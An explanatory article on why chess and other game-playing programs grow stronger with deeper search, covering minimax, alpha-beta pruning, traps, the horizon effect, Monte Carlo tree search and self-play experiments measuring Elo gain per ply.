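# Why a game-playing program can suddenly get much stronger when it looks a few moves further ahead

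## How a game program that looks ahead chooses its move

Most programs that play chess, checkers or four-in-a-row choose a move by looking ahead. The program generates its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on up to a fixed number of moves. It then estimates how good each resulting position is and plays the move that leads to the best position it can force. Shannon (1950) worked out this method for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, when hardly any computers existed. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis about a chess program of that name, reports that almost all chess programs were still using largely the same algorithms 65 years later.

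The distance a program looks ahead is often a single number in its code, and Shannon noted that changing it is an easy way to adjust how well the program plays. Suppose a hobbyist writes a chess program that looks four moves ahead (two by each side), and the hobbyist regularly beats it. The hobbyist then changes only that number, to six or seven, and stops winning. The program contains no new information about openings or endgames, and it scores any single position as it did before. It isn't obvious why two or three extra moves should make so much difference.

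How far ahead a program must look before a person can no longer beat it varies a good deal. Wellons (2010), in *A Modest Chess Engine*, described a program, written in about a week, that looked four moves ahead and judged positions by a fairly simple formula. Neither Wellons nor any of Wellons's friends, all amateurs, could beat it. Looking more than five moves ahead took unreasonably long. Six months later, Wellons (2011) called the same program a "below-average engine".

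### Plies, trees and estimates

Chess players often use "move" for a move and its reply together, so programmers count in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces the word to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel on machine learning. The search depth is the number of plies a program looks ahead before it stops and estimates how good the position is.

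The positions that can arise form a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the positions where the search stops are the leaves. The branching factor is the average number of moves the program considers in a position. Marsland puts it at about 35 for chess.

In principle, a program could choose its move without estimating how good a position is. Shannon pointed out that every chess position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A program that could tell which class a position belongs to would only have to look one ply ahead and pick a move that leads to a winning position, if there was one. This is possible in some games, such as Nim, where players take matches from piles. The program writes the pile sizes in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones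 in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play.

Nobody knows such a rule for chess, so programs use an evaluation function, a formula or network that estimates how good a position is where the search stops. Shannon's example, offered only as an illustration, is a weighted sum of the differences between the two sides:

$$f(P) = \sum_i w_i \,(n_i - n_i')$$

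Here $n_i$ is the number of items of kind $i$ that White has, $n_i'$ is the number Black has, and $w_i$ is the weight of that kind. The weights are 200 for a king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, and 1 for a pawn. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are usually weak, so each of these faults has a weight of −0.5. Each legal move available has a weight of 0.1. Most of the formula is a piece count, and Shannon was clear that such principles are only statistically valid. The side with more material usually wins, but any such principle probably has counterexamples.

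Evaluation functions have since become far more elaborate. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, now uses a neural network that its developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions, but the network's output is still an estimate of who will win.

### Minimax on a small tree

The program works back from its estimates at the leaves to a move using minimax, which means choosing the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent always replies as well as possible. Each earlier position takes the highest value among its continuations if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

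In this example, the program plays White, material is level, and White has two possible moves, A and B, each with two possible replies. The evaluation function is just the number of White's pieces minus the number of Black's. Move A captures a pawn. Black can then make a move that captures nothing, which leaves the count at +1, or capture a pawn in return, which brings it back to 0. Move B captures nothing and leaves one of White's pawns undefended. Black can take the pawn, which lowers the count to −1, or leave it, which keeps the count at 0.

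With a search depth of two plies, Black's best reply to A gives 0 and Black's best reply to B gives −1, so White plays A.

Now let the search run one ply further, so that White gets another move, again with two options in each position:

| White's move | Black's reply | Count after two plies | Counts after White's next move | Value after three plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | quiet move | +1 | +1 or +1 | +1 |
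| A | takes a pawn | 0 | 0 or 0 | 0 |
| B | takes the pawn | −1 | −1 or +4 | +4 |
| B | declines the pawn | 0 | 0 or +3 | +3 |

If Black takes the pawn, White can win a rook, worth 5. If Black declines it, White can win a knight, worth 3. Move A is still worth 0, because Black will choose the lower of +1 and 0. Move B is now worth +3. Using the same formula to count pieces, the program now plays B, which seemed to lose a pawn when the search was one ply shallower.

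A fourth ply could reverse the choice again. Suppose Black defends both the rook and the knight, and White can capture them only with the queen. Black's recapture then turns +4 into −5 and +3 into −6. White would do better to leave both pieces alone, so if no other pieces are captured, B's score returns to −1 and the program chooses A again. Stopping the search in the middle of an exchange like this produces one form of what programmers call the horizon effect.

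Minimax ignores who the opponent is, so apart from deliberate randomness, the program plays the same move in the same position against a beginner as against a champion. Lai gives the example of a move that leads to a better position unless the opponent finds one extremely complicated reply. The move might well work against a weak player, but a minimax program rejects it if the search is deep enough to find that reply.

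### Where the rules replace the estimate

Some leaves need no estimate because the game has ended there. In Lai's outline of the procedure, the program first checks whether the rules already make a position a win, a loss or a draw, and returns that result if they do. If the game is still going and the depth has run out, it calls the evaluation function. If depth remains, it tries each legal move, applies the same procedure to the new position with the depth reduced by one, and keeps the best value.

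A position in which White is a queen ahead counts as +9 by material, but if Black has just given checkmate, it counts as a loss for White. Shannon got the same effect by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms in his formula could add up to.

In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, where Lai gives an upper limit of 362,880 for the size of the whole tree, a program can search every line to the end. It then plays perfectly even if its evaluation function is bad, because it never uses that function. In chess, the search can settle the result this way only when a forced mate or a forced draw is close enough. Otherwise the program still compares estimates, but a deeper search makes them at positions later in the game, when more of the captures and threats have been resolved. *Research Re: Search & Re-search* (Plaat, 1996), a thesis on game-tree search, states that deeper search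 generally improves the quality of the decision.

### What another ply costs

A program cannot search every possible chess game to the end. Shannon estimated that there are $10^{120}$ lines of play, assuming about 30 legal moves in each position and 40 moves by each side. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

The number of leaves is the branching factor raised to the power of the search depth. At 35 moves per position, four plies give $35^4$, or about 1.5 million leaves, and six plies give $35^6$, or about 1.8 billion. Each extra ply multiplies the work by 35, so two extra plies multiply it by 1,225. At a million positions a second, a four-ply search takes about a second and a half and a six-ply search takes about half an hour.

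Most programs avoid much of this work by using alpha-beta pruning, which finds the minimax answer while skipping lines that cannot change it. In the two-ply example above, the program examines A first and finds that it is worth 0. It then turns to B and finds that Black can take the pawn, which scores −1. B can therefore be worth at most −1, since Black will never choose a reply that is better for White. A is better than that, so the program can drop B without looking at Black's other reply. It reaches the same decision after examining three of the four leaves.

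How much the pruning saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. Had it started with B in the example, it would have had to look at all four leaves. If it always tries the best move first, the number of leaves for $W$ moves per position and a depth of $D$ plies falls to

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

where the brackets round $D/2$ up and down to a whole number. Marsland gives this formula and credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof. With $W = 35$ the numbers are these:

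| Search depth in plies | Leaves without pruning | Leaves with ideal alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 7 | 64,339,296,875 | 1,543,499 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 | 3,001,249 |

With ideal pruning, the work grows roughly as $35^{d/2}$ for a depth of $d$ plies, so two extra plies multiply it by about 35 instead of 1,225. The program can therefore look about twice as far ahead in the same time as it could without pruning. Going from four plies to five multiplies the work by about 18, but going from five to six only about doubles it. The increases are uneven because, to establish a position's value, the program needs to examine all the alternatives for one player but only one good answer to each from the other, and the extra plies alternate between the two players.

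Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the program tries the best moves first, and saves nothing with the worst possible order. Real programs only approach the ideal order because, as Lai remarks, a program that could always identify the best move in advance would not need to search. Instead, they estimate a good order, for instance by trying captures of valuable pieces early, or by running a shallower search first and using its results to order the moves for the deeper one.

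Increasing the search depth from four plies to six multiplies the computer's work by between 35, in the best case, and 1,225. Fast hardware makes this increase less noticeable. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines. Even at that speed, an eight-ply search of every line would take about 75 minutes.

Strong programs also search some lines more deeply than others. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) explain in *Chess AI* that when such a program reports a depth of $D$, it has not examined every line to $D$ plies, because it follows promising lines further and cuts unpromising ones short. A depth of 20 in a modern program is therefore not directly comparable to a depth of 4 in a hobbyist's program that searches every line to that depth.

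### Measuring strength

To say how much stronger a program has become, one needs a scale. The usual one is the Elo rating, on which a difference in points corresponds to an expected score between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is $D$ points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A player has an expected score of 0.5 per game against an opponent with the same rating. With a lead of 200 points, the expected score is 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games, which might be 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change it.

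The curve of expected score against rating difference flattens towards both ends, so a hobbyist would find it hard to tell a program 400 points stronger from one 800 points stronger. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the hobbyist is rated 200 points above the four-ply version and 400 points below the deeper one. The hobbyist's expected score per game drops from 0.76 to 0.09. Over ten games, that is the difference between winning most of them and perhaps getting a draw or two. How many points a ply really adds has to be measured.

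### Search by sampling

Some of the strongest programs don't search every line to a fixed depth. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines many times and averages the results. *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015) describes the basic version as a repeated cycle of four steps. The program follows moves from the current position to the edge of the tree it has built so far, adds one new position there, plays random moves from that position to the end of the game, and uses the result to update the average score of every position it passed through. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that replaces the random moves with a neural network's estimate. As it moves down the tree, AlphaZero favours moves that have a high average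 so far, moves that the network rates as likely, and moves that it has seldom tried. In match play, it chooses the move it has visited most. Programs of this type look further ahead by running more cycles, which deepen the tree along the favoured lines. AlphaZero ran 800 cycles per move during training.

Silver and colleagues argue that the odd errors a neural network can make when evaluating particular positions tend to cancel out in an average over many positions. Minimax instead carries the largest errors up to the root, because the side looking for the highest value will pick a position that the evaluation function badly overrates.

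## Chess traps that appear only at a certain depth

In some chess positions, searching one ply further turns a program's highest-scoring move into a lost game. The Légal Trap, named after an eighteenth-century French player, is a short example. It can arise from these moves:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 d6 4.Nc3 Bg4 5.h3 Bh5 6.Nxe5

Each square has a letter for its column and a number for its row, counted from White's side. N means knight, B means bishop and x means a capture. White's knight has just moved from f3 to take a pawn on e5, which opens the line between Black's bishop on h5 and White's queen on d1. Black moves next and can take the queen.

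Suppose a program plays Black and its evaluation function only counts pieces, using Shannon's values. Black is a pawn behind, so the count starts at −1 from Black's side. The program scores the capture of the queen as follows:

| Search depth in plies | Best play found after the capture | Score for Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +8 |
| 2 | White takes the bishop | +5 |
| 3 | White's bishop takes the pawn on f7 with check; Black's king moves to e7 | +7 |
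| 4 | the same, then White's knight on c3 moves to d5: checkmate | loss |

A three-ply search includes the losing line but scores White's check as the loss of one pawn. On the fourth ply, the knight moves to d5 and gives checkmate. White's bishop and two knights cover every free square around the king, and no black piece can take the knight that gives check. A three-ply program therefore takes the queen and loses, while a four-ply program that counts pieces the same way plays something else. The best move is to take the knight on e5 with the knight on c6, which leaves Black a pawn down.

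A program playing White also benefits from searching deeper here. In a four-ply search, taking on e5 appears to lose the queen. A five-ply search shows that taking the queen would be a mistake for Black, so the program scores the move by Black's better replies.

### The level of a trap

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) defined this kind of position in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. If a player's move lets the opponent force a win in $k$ plies, the position after that move is a level-$k$ trap. At level 1, the opponent can win at once. At level 3, the opponent has a move after which every reply allows an immediate win. The level is always odd because the winner makes both the first and the last move. Taking the queen in the example leads to a level-3 trap.

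Minimax detects a level-$k$ trap at depth $k+1$, which is one ply for the mistaken move and $k$ plies for the opponent's win. At depth $k$, the defender still has at least one line in which the game hasn't ended. Minimax scores the mistaken move by the defender's best line, so the move gets an ordinary estimate, which may be low but doesn't prove a loss.

This assumes that the program recognises checkmate as soon as it appears on the board. A program that relied only on Shannon's value of 200 points for the king would have to search two plies further, until White captured the king.

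### How often traps occur

To measure how common traps are in chess, Ramanujan and colleagues took 200 grandmaster games and generated 200 semi-random games, in which each move was random with probability 1/3 and otherwise followed the evaluation function of GNU Chess, a free chess program. They searched the positions after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies for traps at levels 1, 3 and 5. For the semi-random positions at 15 and 31 plies, they also searched level 7.

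Between 7% and 10% of the semi-random positions at ply 31 had a trap, and up to 15% did at ply 47. In the grandmaster games, about 12% of positions at ply 47 had one, or roughly 24 of 200. These figures aren't the rate at which grandmasters blunder, because a position counts if any legal move leads into a trap, including moves no grandmaster would consider. They also leave out most of the ways to go wrong in chess, since they cover only forced wins and many mistakes just lose a piece.

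The same researchers counted those as well in a second paper from 2010. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, defined a soft trap as a position in which the opponent can force an advantage of at least $\Delta$ within $k$ plies:

$$h(s') \ge h(s) + \Delta$$

Of 50 complete grandmaster games, 52% contained at least one position in which a two-ply search and an eight-ply search gave significantly different values for the best move. In one example, Black is in check and a two-ply search moves the king into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can delay the loss with a bishop check, but at best has to give up queen and rook for White's queen. An eight-ply search instead blocks the original check with a pawn, which also makes White's pawn advance less dangerous.

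Ramanujan and colleagues argue from the rules of Go, not from a count, that traps in the strict sense should be very rare in that game. The winner in Go is the player who controls more territory over the whole board, whereas the result in chess depends on a single piece, the king. One line of play in Go can therefore hardly end the game abruptly while another lasts dozens of moves more. Go players can still lose a group of stones in a long forced sequence, such as a ladder, that a shallow search may miss, but the game continues afterwards.

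### Why sampling can miss a short forced win

Ramanujan and colleagues also tested whether Monte Carlo tree search finds these traps. They used a common version called UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees). In a position $s$, UCT follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the move so far, $n(s)$ is the number of visits to the position and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term favours moves that the search has seldom tried, and the constant $c$, here 0.4, sets how strongly. For the opponent, UCT uses the mirror image of this rule.

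UCT could examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. It scores moves from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a trap move should end up near −1. These were the scores in four positions, one for each level:

| Level of the trap | UCT's best move | Best move of a seven-ply minimax search | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
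| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

At level 1 the trap move stands out. At levels 5 and 7 its score is within about 0.01 of the best move's, even though it loses by force. The table has only one position per level, so it doesn't show how often UCT fails like this.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether UCT missed traps simply because it spent too little time on the trap move, which looked unpromising. They started UCT from the trap position itself, so that every cycle passed through it, and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The score soon fell to −1 for the level-3 trap but stayed above −0.15 for levels 5 and 7. UCT still found the level-7 win in some runs, after about five times minimax's effort, but failed in several others.

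UCT put most of its extra effort into positions deeper than the win, because it keeps extending lines that have done well so far. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies deep. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95% went to positions more than seven plies deep, and the search sometimes reached 20 plies.

Averaging makes the problem worse. A forced win may require one particular move at each turn, and the results of all the other moves that UCT tries count towards the average too. Suppose the search has visited a winning position $N$ times with an average result of $v$, and then finds the win. The number of further visits, all returning +1, that it needs to bring the average up to $\tau$ is

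$$C = N\,\frac{\tau - v}{1 - \tau}$$

If the first 1,000 visits averaged 0, UCT needs another 2,333 straight wins to reach an average of 0.7. The opponent's choices add to the work, because as soon as one reply begins to look lost, UCT switches to another and has to find the win again there. In artificial game trees with two moves per position, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the decisive moves. Minimax also has to answer every reply, but it needs to find only one winning answer to settle a position permanently.

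One version of UCT used the GNU Chess evaluation function instead of random games. Even with 50,000 cycles per move, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search with the same function. Extra UCT search did not give chess programs the jump in strength that a few extra plies of minimax give. UCT did much better when neither side had any chess knowledge. It scored 96% against a six-ply minimax program that judged each unfinished position by playing one random game from it.

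The weakness that Ramanujan and colleagues found is specific to plain UCT, and later versions of Monte Carlo tree search cope better with traps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that in Breakthrough, a board game won by the first player to reach the far side, slightly better-informed sample games seemed to be enough to handle traps. Even with random sample games, a variant that records proven wins and losses handled the shallow traps. AlphaZero, with its trained network, later brought Monte Carlo tree search to the top level in many games, though *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) notes that the training takes a colossal amount of computing.

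### The horizon effect

A program that finds a loss within its search depth can also give away material just to delay the loss past that depth. Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example of a three-ply search. After three plies, the program follows any captures still available and then counts the pieces. White is to move and is about to lose the bishop on a4. A black pawn attacks the bishop, and if the bishop retreats to b3, another black pawn advances to c4 and traps it.

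The program first tries the retreat. Black's pawn advances to c4, White makes some other move, and the program sees from the captures that follow that White loses the bishop. It then tries pushing a pawn to e5, where it attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material is level. Black does better to take the pawn, and White uses the third ply to retreat the bishop to b3. The program has now reached its depth limit and considers only captures, so it misses the pawn advance to c4. Since no capture wins the bishop, it concludes that pushing the pawn to e5 loses a pawn but saves the bishop, and it plays that move.

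After Black takes the pawn, the threat to the bishop remains, so the program looks for another way to delay it. White's rook can take a black bishop on d7. Black's knight recaptures, and the search again has just enough depth left for White to retreat the bishop to b3. White has given up a rook for a bishop, and the trapped bishop will still be lost. Berliner had seen programs keep delaying like this for five or six moves in a row, turning a clear advantage into a hopeless position.

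Each delay in this example takes two plies, one for White's sacrifice and one for Black's reply. At a search depth of five plies, White would have to make both sacrifices to push the loss out of the program's view. Together the sacrifices are worth about as much as the bishop, so the program would have little reason to make them. Greater depth therefore helps here, but Berliner noted that similar positions are easy to construct for any depth. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program searched its chosen line two plies further to verify it. This reveals threats that take one move to carry out, but not those that take two.

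A program that searches deeper can still make the same mistake, but only when the threat takes longer to arrive. UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1999), a set of lecture notes, gives a position in which White's rook needs eight plies to reach and capture a trapped black bishop. A program that searches eight plies pushes a pawn with check, which White has to answer, and this delays the capture past the last ply the program searches. The program can keep giving up pawns this way and probably lose the game.

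The horizon effect could keep a program from winning a game it should have won. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first published in 1983, shows a position in which Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the time sacrificed four pawns in succession to delay losing the rook, and ended up with a draw. When Friedel republished the article, he couldn't recreate the mistake, because a chess program running in a web browser won the position even with a thousandth of a second per move.

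Berliner also described an opposite error, the positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early because its search is too shallow to show that a better version will still be available later. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply program pushes it at once, and Black gives up a knight to stop it, leaving White to force mate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White had moved a bishop twice first, Black could not have stopped the pawn from becoming a queen.

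### How programs search past their stated depth

Programs reduce these errors by searching some lines deeper than others. Quiescence search, which Berliner's example already used in a simple form, starts where the main search stops. It considers only captures, and in some programs checks, until the position is quiet enough for the evaluation function. The player to move may also stop capturing, so neither side has to continue a losing exchange. A program with quiescence search would not take a defended rook with its queen just because the recapture was one ply beyond the main search. Programs that include checks limit them because checks can continue forever, whereas captures end when the pieces run out.

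Quiescence search alone doesn't reveal the Légal Trap at a depth of three, because the knight's move to d5 captures nothing and the program remains far ahead in material. A search extension can reveal it by adding depth to a line after certain moves, such as checks, where the outcome of a forced sequence matters and there are few replies. If a program adds one ply whenever a player gives check, White's bishop check on f7 triggers the extra ply, and the program finds the mate with its depth set to three.

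Without a limit, extensions could make a search endless. The UC Irvine notes suggest counting depth in twenty-fourths of a ply and always extending by less than a whole ply, so that every line eventually ends. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a more elaborate system. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe how each side built up credit, in steps of a quarter of a ply, when the search found forced moves. Once a side's credit passed two plies, the program used the excess to search that line more deeply.

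It is hard to say how deeply Deep Blue searched, because it followed some lines much further than others. In three minutes it examined every line to about 12 plies on average. In two positions from the 1997 match, Campbell and colleagues estimated that the longest lines reached between 29 and 40 plies when the nominal depth was 12. The selective search typically reduced the full-width depth by two plies. Stockfish's reported depth counts rounds of search and has, according to its *General terms*, "no simple connection to the actual depth searched". Its FAQ gives a depth of 24 as an example of shallow analysis. The clearest comparisons therefore use one program and change only its depth.

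### From single steps to a steep slope

In any one position, a program either finds a given trap or doesn't. Over a whole game it has to avoid traps dozens of times, so a small change in how often it falls into one has a large effect on the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 40 turns in a game, that on each turn it has a 4% chance of making a losing mistake, and that each extra ply halves this chance:

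| Extra plies | Chance of a losing mistake per turn | Chance of 40 turns without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 2 | 1% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 82% |

Averaged over many games, the program's performance rises steeply but fairly smoothly with depth, because different games contain traps at different depths. No single row marks the point where the program becomes good. The calculation assumes that every extra ply reduces mistakes, which isn't true of all games.

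Trap levels are odd, so odd and even search depths help in different ways. Increasing the depth from four plies to five lets a program find its own five-ply forced wins, and a sixth ply also lets it avoid moves that give the opponent one.

Ramanujan and colleagues point out that a trap is dangerous only if the opponent can find the win. If the opponent never sees five-ply wins, a program loses little by allowing them and can still gain by finding them itself. How sharply the program seems to improve with deeper search therefore depends on how far ahead the person playing it can see.

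Forced wins probably account for only part of the rise in strength. In their paper on soft traps, Ramanujan and colleagues also matched two minimax programs that recognised wins and losses within their search depth but evaluated every other position with a single random game. The six-ply version scored 66% against the two-ply version, a lead of about 115 Elo points for four extra plies, although the random estimates may have hidden some of the benefit. With a useful evaluation function, extra plies also reveal the more common mistakes that lose a piece or a pawn.

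Chess programs keep finding new best moves after the first few plies. *Experimental Results* describes a test in which the chess program DarkThought searched 343 positions to 14 plies. On the fourteenth ply, it still changed its choice of best move in 13.7% of the positions.

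## Chess programs playing copies of themselves at different depths

To find out what an extra ply is worth, a programmer can let a program play a match against a copy of itself that searches one ply less. Both copies use the same evaluation function, so depth is the only difference between them. If the deeper copy takes a share $s$ of the points, its lead in Elo points is

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

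which is the formula for the expected score, solved for the rating difference. If strength really jumped at some depth, one match would have a much larger lead than the matches just before and after it.

### Belle and the programs that followed it

Ken Thompson ran the first matches of this kind with Belle, then the world champion among chess computers. In 20-game matches, Belle at three plies scored 4 points against Belle at four, which puts the four-ply version 241 Elo points ahead. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against Belle at five, a gain of 168 Elo points for the fifth ply. From three plies to eight, the average gain was 246 Elo points per ply. In a second experiment, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other, and the average gain was 217 Elo points per ply.

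Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, listed these results alongside later ones:

| Year | Program | Depths in plies | Average Elo gain per ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 246 | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 217 | 20 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 | 195 | 16 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 | 232 | 16 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 | 228 | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | about 200 | 80 |

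Lotech was a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge. The version that searched deeper kept scoring between 70% and 80% against the shallower one, although most people in the field had expected each new ply to add less than the one before. The Turk's deeper versions did slightly better as the depth rose past six plies.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that each extra ply of search helps a chess program less than the one before, but that this is hard to see in match results. Programs searching nine plies or fewer make many mistakes, and their games against each other are unusually long, so the shallower program has many chances to go wrong. The deeper program can therefore win most games even when its advantage on any single turn is small.

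Heinz was not convinced, and had a more basic objection: the matches were too short. The standard error of a score $s$ over $n$ games is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

When five-ply Belle scored 14.5 out of 20 against four-ply Belle, $s$ was 0.725 and the standard error was 0.10. The 95% range for the true score runs from about 0.53 to 0.92, or 20 to 425 Elo points. The formula overstates the uncertainty somewhat because it treats two draws as a win and a loss. With margins this wide, nobody could tell whether the fifth ply was worth more or less than the fourth. In *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, Heinz (2000) estimated that an experiment would need 400 games per version to show that gains fall with depth, and at least 1,000 to measure how much they fall.

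Together, the early matches are good evidence that searching one ply deeper made a program much stronger at these depths, though they don't show much about whether that gain changed with depth.

### Fritz 6 and the falling gain per ply

Heinz then ran much longer matches with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Versions searching six to twelve plies each played the version one ply below. They played each opening twice, swapping colours, and Heinz switched off the program's learning and its endgame databases. To check the openings, he had two identical eight-ply copies play each other, one always with White, and White scored 52.3%.

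Depth in these matches means the search depth set in the program. Fritz still searched some lines deeper than this and cut others short, as it would in normal play.

The memo of 2000 reported between 1,050 and 3,000 games per match. Heinz later brought every match up to 3,000, for 24,000 games in all including the check. Haworth (2002), in *Self-play*, gives the final figures:

| Depths in plies | Deeper version won | Drew | Lost | Elo gain |
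|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 |

The gain per ply halves between seven and twelve plies. Haworth recalculated the statistics and found the decline even more certain than Heinz had. The small rise from 159 to 169 could easily be chance, since it is about one standard error. No match stands out from its neighbours, so Fritz 6 doesn't suddenly become strong at any depth, though it gains a great deal in total, 890 points over all seven steps.

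The deeper version loses about one game in nine at every depth, but as depth increases it wins less often and draws more often. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, argues that the fall in the Elo figures is partly an artefact of draws. A draw counts as half a point, so two programs that mostly draw end up with similar ratings even if one of them wins nearly all the other games. Stockfish's developers, for example, call a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing win, but it corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points.

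With draws excluded from Heinz's figures, the deeper version scores 81% at six plies against five, 81% at ten against nine, and 75% at twelve against eleven. These scores correspond to leads of 250, 250 and 193 Elo points. By this measure, the value of an extra ply stays level until about ten plies and then falls by roughly a quarter, rather than by half.

Draws matter even more for recent programs. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 gained 15 to 37 points each time its thinking time doubled, and 89% of the games between the eight-second and sixteen-second versions were draws.

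Like DarkThought, the chess program Crafty kept finding new best moves at greater depths. Heinz reports that between 9 and 14 plies, Crafty changed its choice in about 15% to 17% of positions with each new ply, and this rate hardly fell. If Fritz behaved similarly, many of its changes of move at greater depths must have been between moves of nearly equal value, because they won it fewer and fewer games. Guid and Bratko later ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the rate at which returns diminished depended on the values of the positions and the quality of the evaluation function, so there is probably no single curve of diminishing returns for chess.

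### Checkers and Othello

Researchers had reported diminishing gains from deeper search in other games well before Heinz found them in chess. The makers of Chinook, the champion checkers program, had it play against itself with one side searching two plies deeper, up to 21 plies against 19. Mark Brockington ran similar tests with the Othello program Keyano, up to 11 plies against 10. Junghanns and colleagues write that extra plies helped less and less in both games, which made chess look like the exception.

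Heinz's reanalysis removed the contrast, because each match had too few games for the results to demonstrate a decline in checkers, Othello or chess.

The conclusion turned out to be right for checkers anyway. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, noted that the Chinook matches had only 40 games each, with an error of 5 or 6 percentage points. Fierz, who had also written a checkers program, repeated the experiment with much longer matches and found a statistically significant decline.

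Fierz suspected that the cause was how quickly pieces leave the board in checkers, where players must capture when they can. Checkers programs have databases with the correct result of every position with few pieces, and a search can reach these positions very early in the game. From then on the program can't make a losing move. Fierz guessed that a checkers program might have only 20 moves per game in which it could go wrong, and that searching ten plies deeper would cut this to 10 or fewer. In chess the same ten plies might reduce 100 such moves to 90. If so, an extra ply still prevents about as many mistakes per move as before, but the program has fewer moves on which it could make one.

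Fierz concluded that chess would not show the same decline, but the Fritz 6 matches had already shown one without any endgame databases. Databases may well explain part of the decline in checkers, but something else must cause the decline in chess.

### Where the first plies add little

Haworth wondered whether the gain per ply might rise at first and fall only later. The website rebel13.nl has results for two programs that bear on this. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 and ProDeo 2.2, a program of an older design, each played copies of themselves one step of depth apart:

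| Change in depth setting | Gain for Stockfish 9 | Gain for ProDeo 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 23 | 429 |
| 2 to 3 | 20 | 340 |
| 4 to 5 | 150 | 244 |
| 6 to 7 | 207 | 187 |
| 8 to 9 | 254 | 142 |
| 10 to 11 | 170 | 134 |
| 12 to 13 | 124 | 102 |
| 15 to 16 | 83 | 98 |

ProDeo gains most from its first extra plies, while Stockfish gains almost nothing from them. Stockfish's gain from each further ply then grows up to a depth setting of 9 and shrinks after that. Past 20, its gains are mostly around 30 points. The last matches for both programs had only 100 or 200 games, so small differences between their results mean little.

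Stockfish probably starts slowly because it discards most moves without examining them properly, and at low depth settings it has no later rounds of search to correct this. When Stockfish 8 and ProDeo played each other at equal depths, ProDeo scored 92% at a depth of 4 but only 30% at a depth of 12. The gain per ply can therefore rise because of how a program prunes its search.

The same pattern also occurs in programs that choose moves by random sampling. In *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*, Althoefer (2010) had such programs play copies with more resources. The side with more resources could score closer to 50% at very small budgets as well as at large ones, so its advantage was greatest somewhere in between.

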